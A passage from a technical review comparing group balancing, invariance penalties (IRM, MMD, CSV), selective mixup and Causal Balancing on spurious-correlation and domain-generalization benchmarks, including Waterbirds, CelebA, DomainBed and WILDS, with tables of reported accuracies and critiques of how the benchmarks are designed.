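The method of choosing settings also worked against the penalties. The validation data had the same link between source and label as the training data, so a model could score well at both sources by using the shortcut, and selecting settings by this score gave strong penalties no advantage. For MMD, the search selected a weight of about 0.1, the bottom of the permitted range, on five of the six datasets. For IRM, it selected settings that delayed the full penalty until after training ended on four datasets. On SHAC, for example, the full penalty would have started at step 3,211, but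 training lasted 500 steps.

These results therefore show how the penalties perform when tuned without data from the changed distribution, a realistic situation. They don't show the best that a strong penalty could achieve. Balancing is easier to use in this situation because its strength doesn't need tuning. Stopping ordinary training at a different checkpoint would not have solved the problem, because at every checkpoint its accuracy was far lower after the reversal than on data like the training data.

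The experiments also covered only one kind of problem. They used a single cue with two values, which the researchers knew for every training example, and tested only one strength and direction of the correlation between cue and label in the training data. Tan and colleagues note that performance patterns may change with the direction. They also point out that subsampling becomes much harder when a cue has hundreds of values, such as a patient's medications, because the rarest value limits how much data remains. A continuous cue, such as exposure to pollution, has no natural groups to balance.

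### The older group benchmarks

Most earlier comparisons use four datasets in which researchers have labelled both the class and the cue. The counts below are for training data. For CivilComments, the counts use a simplified cue, which is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities.

| Dataset | Classes | Cue | Examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
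| CelebA | Blond, not blond | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment, neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
| CivilComments | Toxic, not toxic | Mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without a mention |

Waterbirds has the smallest groups and a very strong link:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
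| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly. Sagawa and colleagues, who created the dataset, identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues give the same counts but swap both the birds and the backgrounds, which would make those 56 images landbirds on water.

In MultiNLI, the cue is a negation word. Of the sentence pairs that contain one, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, but only 7% of all pairs contain one. In CivilComments, the cue is a mention of an identity, and its link to toxicity is weak. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

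Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with more elaborate methods on all four datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and trained each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
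| Reweighting classes only | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

GroupDRO's higher mean comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it led by 8.4 points. Without that dataset, subsampling averages 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for GroupDRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is an exception because the negation words help with only a small proportion of the examples. Because subsampling discards most of the examples, each pass through the data took five minutes, compared with 39 for GroupDRO.

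The comparison supports balancing as a simple alternative to GroupDRO. It included no invariance penalty, so it can't show whether balancing is better than IRM or MMD.

The results also depend heavily on how the settings are chosen. Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA for ordinary training with the same kind of network. The table's figures of 85.5% and 79.7% are much higher, probably largely because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they used average validation accuracy instead, the mean fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 10.4 for subsampling and 14.9 for GroupDRO. The drop for ordinary training was about three times the 5.3 points that subsampling added.

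### Resampling inside another method

LISA, another method in the toolkit, scored close to the balancing methods, although it was not designed to balance the data. It averaged 0.62 on the first three datasets and 0.60 on the others. LISA is a form of selective mixup. Ordinary mixup replaces a random pair of examples with a weighted average of their inputs and the same weighted average of their labels. Selective mixup restricts which examples can be paired, for example to those from the same domain with different labels.

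Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) point out in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that this restriction also changes how often each kind of example appears. At hospital A in the earlier example, the 400 ill patients each get a healthy partner from A, and the 100 healthy patients each get an ill one. Training then draws 500 ill and 500 healthy examples from A, many of them repeats. The same happens at B, so the choice of pairs balances the data before any blending takes place, and the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis.

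The effect is weaker if a partner must have a different label but can come from either hospital. This makes the two labels equally common overall, but they already were in this example, and hospital A still supplies 80% of the ill patients. So only some versions of selective mixup remove the link between hospital and label.

Teney and colleagues separated the effects of selection and blending in selective mixup by training on the same selected pairs without blending them. They tested five datasets with nine random seeds for each method. On Waterbirds, the best version of selective mixup did no better than drawing all four groups equally often. On CivilComments, the best selection rule worked better without blending, and no variant beat sampling the groups equally. Many of these experiments used simple classifiers on fixed features, but fine-tuning whole networks gave similar results.

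Blending helped in some cases. On a dataset of yearbook portraits to be classified as male or female, blending pairs from the same class improved accuracy, even though this rule alone doesn't change the class frequencies. Combining it with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result on that dataset. Resampling therefore explains much, but not all, of selective mixup's success.

### Where resampling hurts

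Resampling can also make a model worse. In another of the five datasets, the task is to assign arXiv preprints to one of 172 subject categories from their titles, and the test data come from later years. Sampling every category equally often gave far lower accuracy than ordinary training. The category frequencies in the test data were closer to those in the training data than to equal shares, so the correction was much too strong. Sampling each time period equally often was a milder correction and worked much better.

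The joint balancing formula would have avoided this problem, because it preserves each label's overall frequency. Making all groups equally large, as many experiments do, can cause the same overcorrection.

In all five datasets, the test data, or the way researchers scored them, were also more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues call this a "regression toward the mean" and consider it an accidental property of the benchmarks. They tested the idea by swapping the training and test periods of the yearbook data, so that the classes became less balanced from training to test. The methods that had improved accuracy on the original data reduced it on the swapped data.

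Worst-group accuracy similarly gives a group of 56 images as much weight as one of 3,498. This is reasonable if every group matters equally or if the future mix of groups is unknown. The metric is less informative about a system whose future data will look much like its training data.

Teney and colleagues also found that published results varied considerably for supposedly identical methods and datasets, and that the code of Idrissi and colleagues duplicated some CivilComments data, so they reran every baseline in their own code. These discrepancies also make small differences between papers weak evidence.

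### A penalty that compares groups

The best case for a penalty comes from Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*. Their penalty, conditional spurious variation (CSV), compares a model's average loss between cue values, separately for each label:

CSV = sum over labels *y* of P(*y*) × (highest − lowest average loss among cue values, given *y*).

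In the two-hospital example, suppose a classifier follows the marker and gives its predicted label a probability of 80%. Its average loss for ill patients is 0.22 at A and 1.61 at B, a difference of 1.39. The difference for healthy patients is the same, so CSV is 1.39. CSV is zero for a classifier that uses only the lung finding. CSV therefore detects a shortcut that IRM and V-REx miss in this example.

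Yi and colleagues proved that if a correlation shift leaves the label frequencies and the examples within each group the same, the loss on the new data can differ from the training loss by at most CSV, plus the usual gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data from the same distribution. When the illness rates at the two hospitals swap, the marker classifier's loss rises from 0.50 to 1.33, an increase of 0.83, which is within the limit of 1.39.

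The CSV penalty acts like reweighting that adapts during training. In the average training loss, ill patients at A have a weight of 0.4 and ill patients at B have a weight of 0.1. If the loss is higher at B, a penalty of strength λ adds 0.5λ to B's weight and subtracts 0.5λ from A's. At λ = 0.3, both weights are 0.25, as in joint balancing. A larger λ gives even more weight to the group with the higher loss until the two losses are equal. CSV needs the same information as joint balancing.

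The experiments compared methods with and without group-balanced sampling. The CSV penalty used balanced batches only to estimate the differences between groups, and its average loss came from ordinary batches. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Sampling | Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No penalty | 41.8 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
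| Ordinary | IRM | 86.1 | 79.4 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary | GroupDRO | 87.2 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 65.1 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary | CSV | 91.0 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 79.6 |
| Balanced | No penalty | 85.6 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 70.0 | 78.8 |
| Balanced | IRM | 88.9 | 87.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Balanced | GroupDRO | 88.3 | 87.8 | 77.4 | 69.4 | 80.7 |
| Balanced | CSV | 91.8 | 88.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 82.3 |

Two of the MultiNLI scores differ from the published summary, which gives 78.6% for CSV and 77.6% for GroupDRO with balanced sampling. The detailed results list a lower accuracy for another group for both methods. With this correction, GroupDRO is slightly ahead of CSV.

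Balanced sampling alone raised the mean by 23 points. Adding IRM changed the mean by only 0.1 points, with a gain on CelebA and a loss on CivilComments. CSV scored 3.5 points higher than balanced sampling alone. Most of that lead came from CelebA and MultiNLI, and on Waterbirds it was only 0.7 points. The published tables don't report variation between runs for these four datasets. Standard deviations in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments were often one or two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

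The penalties' large gains under ordinary sampling also call for some caution. Ordinary training averaged 55.7% here but 73.5% when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it, which is close to IRM's 75.2% in this table. The two papers used different procedures, so this comparison is rough, but much of IRM's apparent advantage could come from a weak baseline. CSV's advantage is easier to explain because its penalty directly increases the influence of groups on which the model does badly.

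### How strong the correlation is

Another experiment by Yi and colleagues shows that the benefit of a penalty can depend on the strength of the cue. They gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own pair of colours, one for the digit and one for the background. A fixed share of the 60,000 training images used these pairs, and the rest had random colours. IRM treated the two kinds of image as two domains. The table shows accuracy in percent on test images with random colours. On a second test set, where each digit had a new fixed pair of colours, IRM again did worse than ordinary training when the share was 80% or 90% and better when it was 95% or 99%.

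| Training images with fixed colours | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 63.8 |
| IRM | 91.2 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 76.6 |
| GroupDRO | 96.6 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 76.8 |
| CSV | 98.0 | 96.7 | 94.3 | 81.3 |

With 12,000 randomly coloured images, ordinary training learned the shapes well, and IRM reduced accuracy by about five points. With only 600 such images, IRM was almost 13 points more accurate than ordinary training. The experiment didn't include ordinary training on balanced data, so it can't show whether balancing would have achieved the same gain.

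Here the link between colour and digit differed greatly between the two domains, which gives IRM the information it needs. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied this difference on Colored MNIST. As the training domains became more diverse, both ordinary training and IRM improved, and IRM gained more in worst-group accuracy. When the domains did not differ in this way, worst-group accuracy stayed low even with more data. This fits the weak results for IRM in DeconDTN-Toolkit, where neither source on its own contained evidence that the spurious link could change.

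*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compared ordinary training with IRM on the usual Waterbirds data, where 95% of the birds have their typical background, and on a version where all of them do. IRM raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 76.2% on the first and from 46.4% to 57.0% on the second. Joint balancing is impossible on the second version because two of the four groups are empty. The theory gives no clear reason why IRM should help there, since no training image has a bird on an atypical background. The standard deviations were also large, at 6.9 points for ordinary training and 5.4 for IRM, so the gain is tentative.

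### Many methods and several kinds of shift

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison, covering 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. The methods included IRM, CORAL, MMD, GroupDRO and several kinds of resampling. Existing methods improved performance on rare groups for some kinds of shift but not for others.

To distinguish these kinds, the researchers divide a classifier's prediction into three factors:

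P(*y* | *x*) = [P(core | *y*) / P(core)] × [P(*a* | *y*, core) / P(*a* | core)] × P(*y*),

where *a* is a property such as the hospital. For a patient at hospital A with a positive lung finding, the first and third factors together give a 75% probability of illness. The second is 0.8/0.65, or 1.23, because A treats 80% of the ill patients but only 65% of all patients with a positive finding. Multiplying the two gives 92%, the same probability as before. Joint balancing sets the second factor to 1.

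The framework distinguishes four basic shifts. In a *spurious correlation*, the property is correlated with a particular label in training but not in testing. In *attribute imbalance*, some values of the property are rare in training, and in *class imbalance*, some labels are. In *attribute generalization*, some values of the property occur only in testing, as when a new hospital starts sending scans. Real datasets often combine several of these shifts.

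By this classification, only four of the 12 datasets contain a substantial spurious correlation. These include Waterbirds and CelebA but not MultiNLI or CivilComments. Yang and colleagues list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance and CivilComments under both attribute and class imbalance. A high score on these two may therefore reflect better performance on rare kinds of text more than the removal of a shortcut. That would also fit GroupDRO's unusual lead on MultiNLI, since the method concentrates on whichever group is hardest.

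The study also found that, for datasets without group labels, choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class was surprisingly effective. This requires only class labels. It can work when a rare group accounts for many of one class's errors, but it is less informative when accuracy is equal across classes, as in the two-hospital example, where the marker rule scores 80% on both.

Yang and colleagues found that improving worst-group accuracy can harm other measures, including precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. The CelebA results of Yi and colleagues show how large this effect can be. The test data contain 180 blond men and 7,535 men with other hair colours. Without balancing or a penalty, the model recognized 41.8% of the blond men and wrongly called 0.5% of the others blond. With balanced sampling, these figures rose to 85.6% and 5.3%. The balanced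 model found about twice as many blond men, but its precision among men fell from 67% to about 28%.

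## Benchmarks with domains never seen in training

In the experiments with known groups, every kind of test example also occurred in training, and only their proportions changed. A hospital that buys a classifier faces a different problem, because the training data include none of its scans. These benchmarks simulate that situation by holding out whole domains for testing. On most of them, careful ordinary training does about as well as invariance penalties, and balancing adds little. The clear exception is Colored MNIST, whose designers built in a strong spurious cue.

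### How DomainBed compares methods

Researchers used to test methods for unseen domains with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning, so their published scores were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) therefore introduced DomainBed, a software package that includes seven image datasets and runs all methods under the same conditions. The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM), averaged over the test domains.

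| Dataset | Domains | Classes | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 links between colour and label | 2 | 51.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 10 | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 5 | 77.5% |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 85.5% |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, photographs | 65 | 66.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 4 locations of wildlife cameras | 10 | 46.1% |
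| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 345 | 40.9% |

DomainBed holds out each domain in turn and trains on the others. It tunes every method with 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so their error estimates include variation from the random search. Except on the two MNIST datasets, all methods started from ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images. These image changes can themselves weaken some cues.

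Someone then has to choose among the 20 trained models without knowing the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for this choice, and they compared three:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on these images.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each combination of settings several times, leaving out a different training domain each time. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted domains and retrains on all of them.
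- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, but it helps to show what a method could achieve.

### Ordinary training matched the specialized methods

The study trained 58,000 models and compared 14 methods. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and six of the other methods.

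| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| MMD | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point. In their table, however, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, though they found no statistically significant improvement. They recommend either ERM or CORAL.

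The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. With the smaller ResNet-18, ERM's average fell from 66.6% to 62.8%. The MNIST datasets use neither network, so the whole drop came from the other five, where it averaged 5.3 points. A stronger network also helps explain why ERM averaged 81.9% on four of the datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best earlier results.

The near-tie is partly a result of how the comparison was designed. Most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, for example when the penalty's weight is close to zero, so a search over settings can always choose something close to ordinary training. The comparison also provides little evidence about joint balancing, because none of the methods received cue labels and GroupDRO weighted whole domains instead of groups defined by label and cue.

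*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) offers an explanation of why penalties gain so little. Many methods learned features that were invariant across the training domains but still varied on unseen ones. In other cases, the features became more invariant everywhere but less informative about the unseen domains.

WILDS tests similar methods on shifts that arise in practice. Its Camelyon17 dataset tests models on an unseen hospital, where, according to Li and colleagues, cues such as differences in staining and sample collection may stop working. Other WILDS datasets use images from wildlife cameras in new places or satellite images from later years. Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on new domains than on data like the training data, and that CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO did not reliably close the gap.

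### Causal Balancing infers the cue

Joint balancing normally needs the cue's value for every example, which DomainBed doesn't provide. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, infer it instead. They assume that the label Y and a hidden variable Z together produce the image:

X = f(Y, Z) + noise.

The function f is the same in every domain, but the link between Y and Z can change. Z would include the colour in Colored MNIST and the artistic style in PACS.

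The first step is to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct data. One estimates Z from an image and its label, and the other reconstructs the image from Z and the label. Because the second network receives the label, Z only has to carry the rest of the image's content. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the estimates of Z close to a distribution learned for each combination of label and domain.

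These distributions give each image a *propensity score*, the probability of each label given Z in that domain:

P(Y = y | Z) = P(Z | y) P(y) / sum over labels y′ of P(Z | y′) P(y′).

Statisticians developed such scores for medical studies without random assignment. Researchers use them to compare treated and untreated patients who were equally likely to receive the treatment, so that differences in patients' backgrounds don't distort the result. Here the label takes the place of the treatment.

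To build a training batch, the method draws random images from each training domain. For each image, it picks *a* other labels at random. For each of those labels, it finds the image in the same domain that has that label and the closest propensity score. The original images and their matches go into the batch. In Colored MNIST, a green image from one class would be matched with a green image from the other, so green would no longer predict the class.

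In the two-hospital example, matching would pair ill and healthy patients within each hospital, as one version of selective mixup does. This wouldn't require an autoencoder, which becomes useful when the cue varies within a domain, as colour does.

With *m* classes and perfect matches, the probability of a label given the cue becomes

[*a*/(*m* − 1) + (*m* − *a* − 1)/(*m* − 1) × original probability] / (*a* + 1).

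Matching every other label (*a* = *m* − 1) makes this probability 1/*m*, which is complete balance. With ten classes and four matches, a label's probability given the cue drops from 90% to 19%, compared with 10% under complete balance. More matches bring the data closer to balance, but later matches tend to be less close because real images rarely have identical scores. In an experiment on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, accuracy rose with the first few matches, then levelled off or declined slightly.

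### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues proved that training on balanced data is minimax optimal. Each possible domain has a best classifier, and of these, the one for balanced data has the lowest loss in its worst domain.

The proof compares each classifier with uniform guessing. The balanced classifier never has a higher loss than guessing, whatever the link between label and cue. The theorem assumes that the possible domains are diverse enough for every classifier trained on correlated data to do worse than guessing in at least one of them.

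In the two-hospital example, guessing has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The classifier that uses only the lung finding has a loss of 0.56 both before and after the illness rates swap. The best classifier for the original data, which combines marker and finding, has a loss of 0.42 before the swap and 1.06 afterwards. The guarantee therefore concerns the worst case, and the balanced classifier can be worse in a domain where the original link persists.

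The theorem also assumes that a noise-free image determines both its label and its cue, and that a model can recover the two separately. This excludes entangled features, such as the band of noise in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment, where the band's colour depended on both label and cue. Balancing the data here also makes all labels equally common, which can overcorrect when label frequencies in the test domain are unequal.

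A second theorem states when the autoencoder can recover the hidden variable, up to simple transformations:

number of classes × number of training domains > *n* × *k*.

Here *n* is the number of dimensions of Z, and *k* is the number of quantities that describe how each dimension varies. For a normal distribution, *k* is 1 if only the mean changes and 2 if the variance changes too. Colored MNIST has two classes and two training domains, which allows three dimensions at *k* = 1. VLCS has five classes and three training domains, which allows seven at *k* = 2. DomainNet has 345 classes and five training domains, far more than needed for the 64 dimensions the researchers used.

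Additional classes can therefore make up for a shortage of domains, unlike in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem on IRM. But the distribution of Z also has to differ enough between combinations of label and domain, so adding near-identical hospitals wouldn't help. The theorem further assumes that the dimensions of Z are independent given the label and domain, that their distributions belong to a broad standard family, and that the autoencoder fits the true distribution perfectly, which a finite dataset can't guarantee.

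### Most of the gain comes from Colored MNIST

Wang and colleagues added their balanced batches to four methods in DomainBed. They kept each method's existing settings and used training-domain validation to choose the number of matches. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with balancing for three of the methods.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 → 60.1 | 52.0 → 59.2 | 51.5 → 66.6 |
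| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 → 97.7 | 97.7 → 96.8 | 98.0 → 97.7 |
| VLCS | 77.5 → 76.1 | 78.5 → 76.5 | 78.8 → 76.4 |
| PACS | 85.5 → 86.1 | 83.5 → 85.2 | 86.2 → 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 → 67.1 | 64.3 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 69.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 → 48.0 | 47.6 → 46.5 | 47.6 → 47.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 → 42.6 | 33.9 → 40.5 | 41.5 → 43.9 |
| Mean of all seven | 66.6 → 68.2 | 65.4 → 67.0 | 67.5 → 69.7 |
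| Mean without Colored MNIST | 69.1 → 69.6 | 67.6 → 68.4 | 70.1 → 70.2 |

CORAL with balancing had the highest average accuracy in the comparison, which included 20 published baselines. But almost all of CORAL's gain came from Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, balancing improved CORAL by only 0.1 points and ERM by 0.5. The fourth method, GroupDRO, gained 0.5 points over all seven datasets, from 64.8% to 65.3%. The evidence that balancing improves accuracy on unseen domains in general is therefore much weaker than the overall averages suggest.

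The overall change outside Colored MNIST is small because larger gains and losses on individual datasets cancel out. CORAL gained 2.4 points on DomainNet and lost 2.4 on VLCS. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on DomainNet and OfficeHome to their many classes, which let the autoencoder recover more dimensions. VLCS has varied photographs but few classes and domains. In Rotated MNIST, all digits in a domain have the same rotation and the classes are balanced, so there is nothing to correct and imperfect matches only add noise.

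CORAL may benefit most because balancing brings the domains' distributions closer together and CORAL's penalty does the same for their features. GroupDRO relies on differences between the domains, which balancing reduces. Wang and colleagues recommend their method for data with many classes or domains, preferably combined with a penalty that matches distributions. Finding each match requires searching the domain's data, but this can be done once before training.

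### The selection rule can reverse the ranking

The Colored MNIST average covers three very different test domains. ERM scored 71.7% and 72.9% on the two where colour usually agrees with the label, but 10.0% on the third, where that correlation is reversed. The next table shows accuracy (%) on the reversed domain under two selection rules.

| Method | Training-domain validation, ordinary batches | Training-domain validation, balanced | Test-domain validation, ordinary batches | Test-domain validation, balanced |
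|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 37.6 | 28.7 | 38.4 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 31.1 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 17.0 | 36.8 | 44.8 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 57.2 | 31.1 | 60.5 |

Balanced ERM scores 37.6% and ordinary IRM 10.2% with training-domain validation, but IRM scores 58.5% and balanced ERM 38.4% with test-domain validation. Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training-domain validation images and shape for only 75%, so training-domain validation selects a model that follows colour even if IRM learned to use shape under another setting. This hurts balanced ERM less because balancing changes the data on which every candidate model trains.

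A developer who has no labelled data from the new domain can't use test-domain validation, so balancing is the better choice here. The higher IRM score is still evidence that the penalty can work, and that the main obstacle in this case is choosing its strength.

Leave-one-domain-out validation doesn't solve the problem. When one of the two training domains is the reversed one, each candidate model trains on a domain where colour correlates with the label in one direction and is validated on a domain where the correlation is reversed. A model that relies on colour then scores 10% to 20% in validation, below a model that guesses at random. ERM's average under this rule was 36.7%, which matches the average of two scores of 50% and one of 10%.

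Even with balancing, ERM stayed below the 50% expected from guessing on the reversed domain, so it still relied on colour. Shape alone would give 75%. The autoencoder had only three hidden dimensions, which may explain its poor matches. On the version with ten digits and ten colours, where the autoencoder had 16, balancing raised ERM from 14.3% to 69.8% with training-domain validation. The ranking didn't reverse with test-domain validation on this version, where balanced ERM scored 70.5% and ordinary IRM 45.4%.

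### Do these benchmarks test spurious cues?

A method that removes a spurious cue can help only if the cue misleads the model in the test domain. The first version of the DomainBed paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), pointed out that Colored MNIST is unusual. In the other six datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably carries no information about the label. For example, knowing that an image is a sketch reveals little about which animal it shows.

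Later work makes the same distinction. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) observes that class frequencies differ less between domains in standard benchmarks such as VLCS than in datasets built around spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that in the WILDS satellite dataset, label frequencies differ between African and other regions, but the test images come from later years and don't reverse that link. *NICO++* (2023) presents a stable relation between images and labels as a strength of its benchmark. This stability is reasonable for testing unfamiliar backgrounds, but it makes the benchmark less suitable for testing a misleading cue.

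In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned this criticism into a test. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate on new domains, which is called "accuracy on the line". A harmful cue should break this pattern, as in the two-hospital example, where the marker rule is more accurate than the lung rule on the original data but less accurate after the swap.

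Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. ERM can succeed on them because using every correlation in the training data does little harm there. They suggest building better benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation.

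Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, reports that the researchers also advise against relying on averages across datasets. The Causal Balancing results show why, since a large effect on one of the seven datasets made the average improvement look general.

Averages within a dataset can mislead too. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) searched the test data of leading benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on training-like data do worse. It found large ones, sometimes more than half of the data, with correlations between the two accuracies as low as −0.9. Some such subsets would be expected because the search selected for negative correlation. Their size and the recognizable content their images share are stronger evidence that these benchmarks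 may contain harmful cues after all, whose effect is hidden when accuracy is averaged over all the test images.

Results from clinical data suggest that the type of shift matters. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations and reversed them in the test domain. Domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme and ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained without the spurious correlation.

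*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives a theoretical reason for this difference. Methods that compare domains or groups do well when the cue has few dimensions and changes strongly, as colour does. The shifts in most DomainBed datasets are subtler and involve many dimensions, which can violate the conditions that make a cue learnable from the data.

### Label noise makes cues more attractive

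Colored MNIST also differs from most photograph collections because a quarter of its labels are wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied whether this label noise explains when penalties help. They analysed linear models that could memorize every training example, and assumed that the core feature determines the true label.

Suppose the cue agrees with the true label for 90% of 1,000 examples. Without noise, a classifier that uses the core feature has nothing to memorize, while one that uses the cue has to memorize 100 exceptions. If a random 25% of the labels are then flipped, the core classifier has to memorize 250 examples and the cue classifier 300. The core feature's advantage has shrunk from 100 examples to 50. In general it is

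*n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

where *n* is the number of examples, γ is the share in which the cue agrees with the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels. Since gradient descent favours small weights, this smaller advantage may no longer be enough if the core feature itself needs larger weights than the cue. In simulations, noise raised the error on the rare groups much more than on the common ones, although collecting more data reduced both.

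Qiao and Low found that IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO resist this effect because of how they change the optimization, while ERM and mixup do not. This resistance gave the three methods an advantage in synthetic experiments with strong spurious cues and considerable noise. On real datasets with added noise, however, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that the three methods beat ERM. They suggest that ERM's reliance on spurious cues may be less severe in practice than in theory.

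This kind of noise also causes a problem for balancing. In the example with 25% noise, the cue disagrees with the recorded label for 300 examples, and 225 of these are mislabelled. Joint balancing gives the 300 examples half the total weight, which raises the share of wrong labels in the training signal from 25% to 39%. Colored MNIST avoids this because its designers chose the colours after flipping the labels, so the wrong labels are spread evenly over the groups.

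### What large pretrained models have changed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on the quality of the pretrained network. Later scores fit this view. On DomainNet, HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists a best result of 65.5%, compared with 40.9% for ERM in the original study. The leading method uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and needs no training images from DomainNet's other domains. On Terra Incognita, HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists 69.6% for a method that combines CORAL with a newer network. With ResNet-50, CORAL reached 47.6%, only 1.5 points more than ERM.

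These scores come from papers that used different networks, pretraining data and training methods, so the increases can't be attributed to any one cause. But the increases of more than 20 points are many times larger than the differences between ERM and the penalties in DomainBed.

Better networks have not produced a clear winner among the methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still reports that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM, but this is based on earlier comparisons, not a direct test of penalties on the largest models. The study itself tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 models, some of which started from CLIP. The predictions worked well for artificial image corruptions but generally failed for natural shifts. A hospital therefore can't rely on such a method to tell whether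 a classifier will fail on its scans, and needs some labelled scans of its own.

Large-scale pretraining also makes it harder to say which domains are unseen. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual protocol may leak information about the test data. A model pretrained on web images has almost certainly seen sketches and clip art, even if a benchmark withholds them during fine-tuning. Its high score then reflects the breadth of its pretraining data more than an ability to generalize from photographs to sketches.

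That pretraining helps when the network is deployed, but as long as the network still makes some mistakes, fine-tuning on the original 1,000 scans will reward it for using the hospital marker.

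## Observations of medical, language and agent systems

In the benchmarks above, researchers knew the cue or chose the test domains in advance. Nobody has a complete list of the cues in a working medical or language system, so a remedy can remove one cue and leave others. Few studies of such systems tune balancing and invariance penalties equally on the same data. These studies are more useful for showing how much a cue matters in practice and whether a particular remedy reduces its effect.

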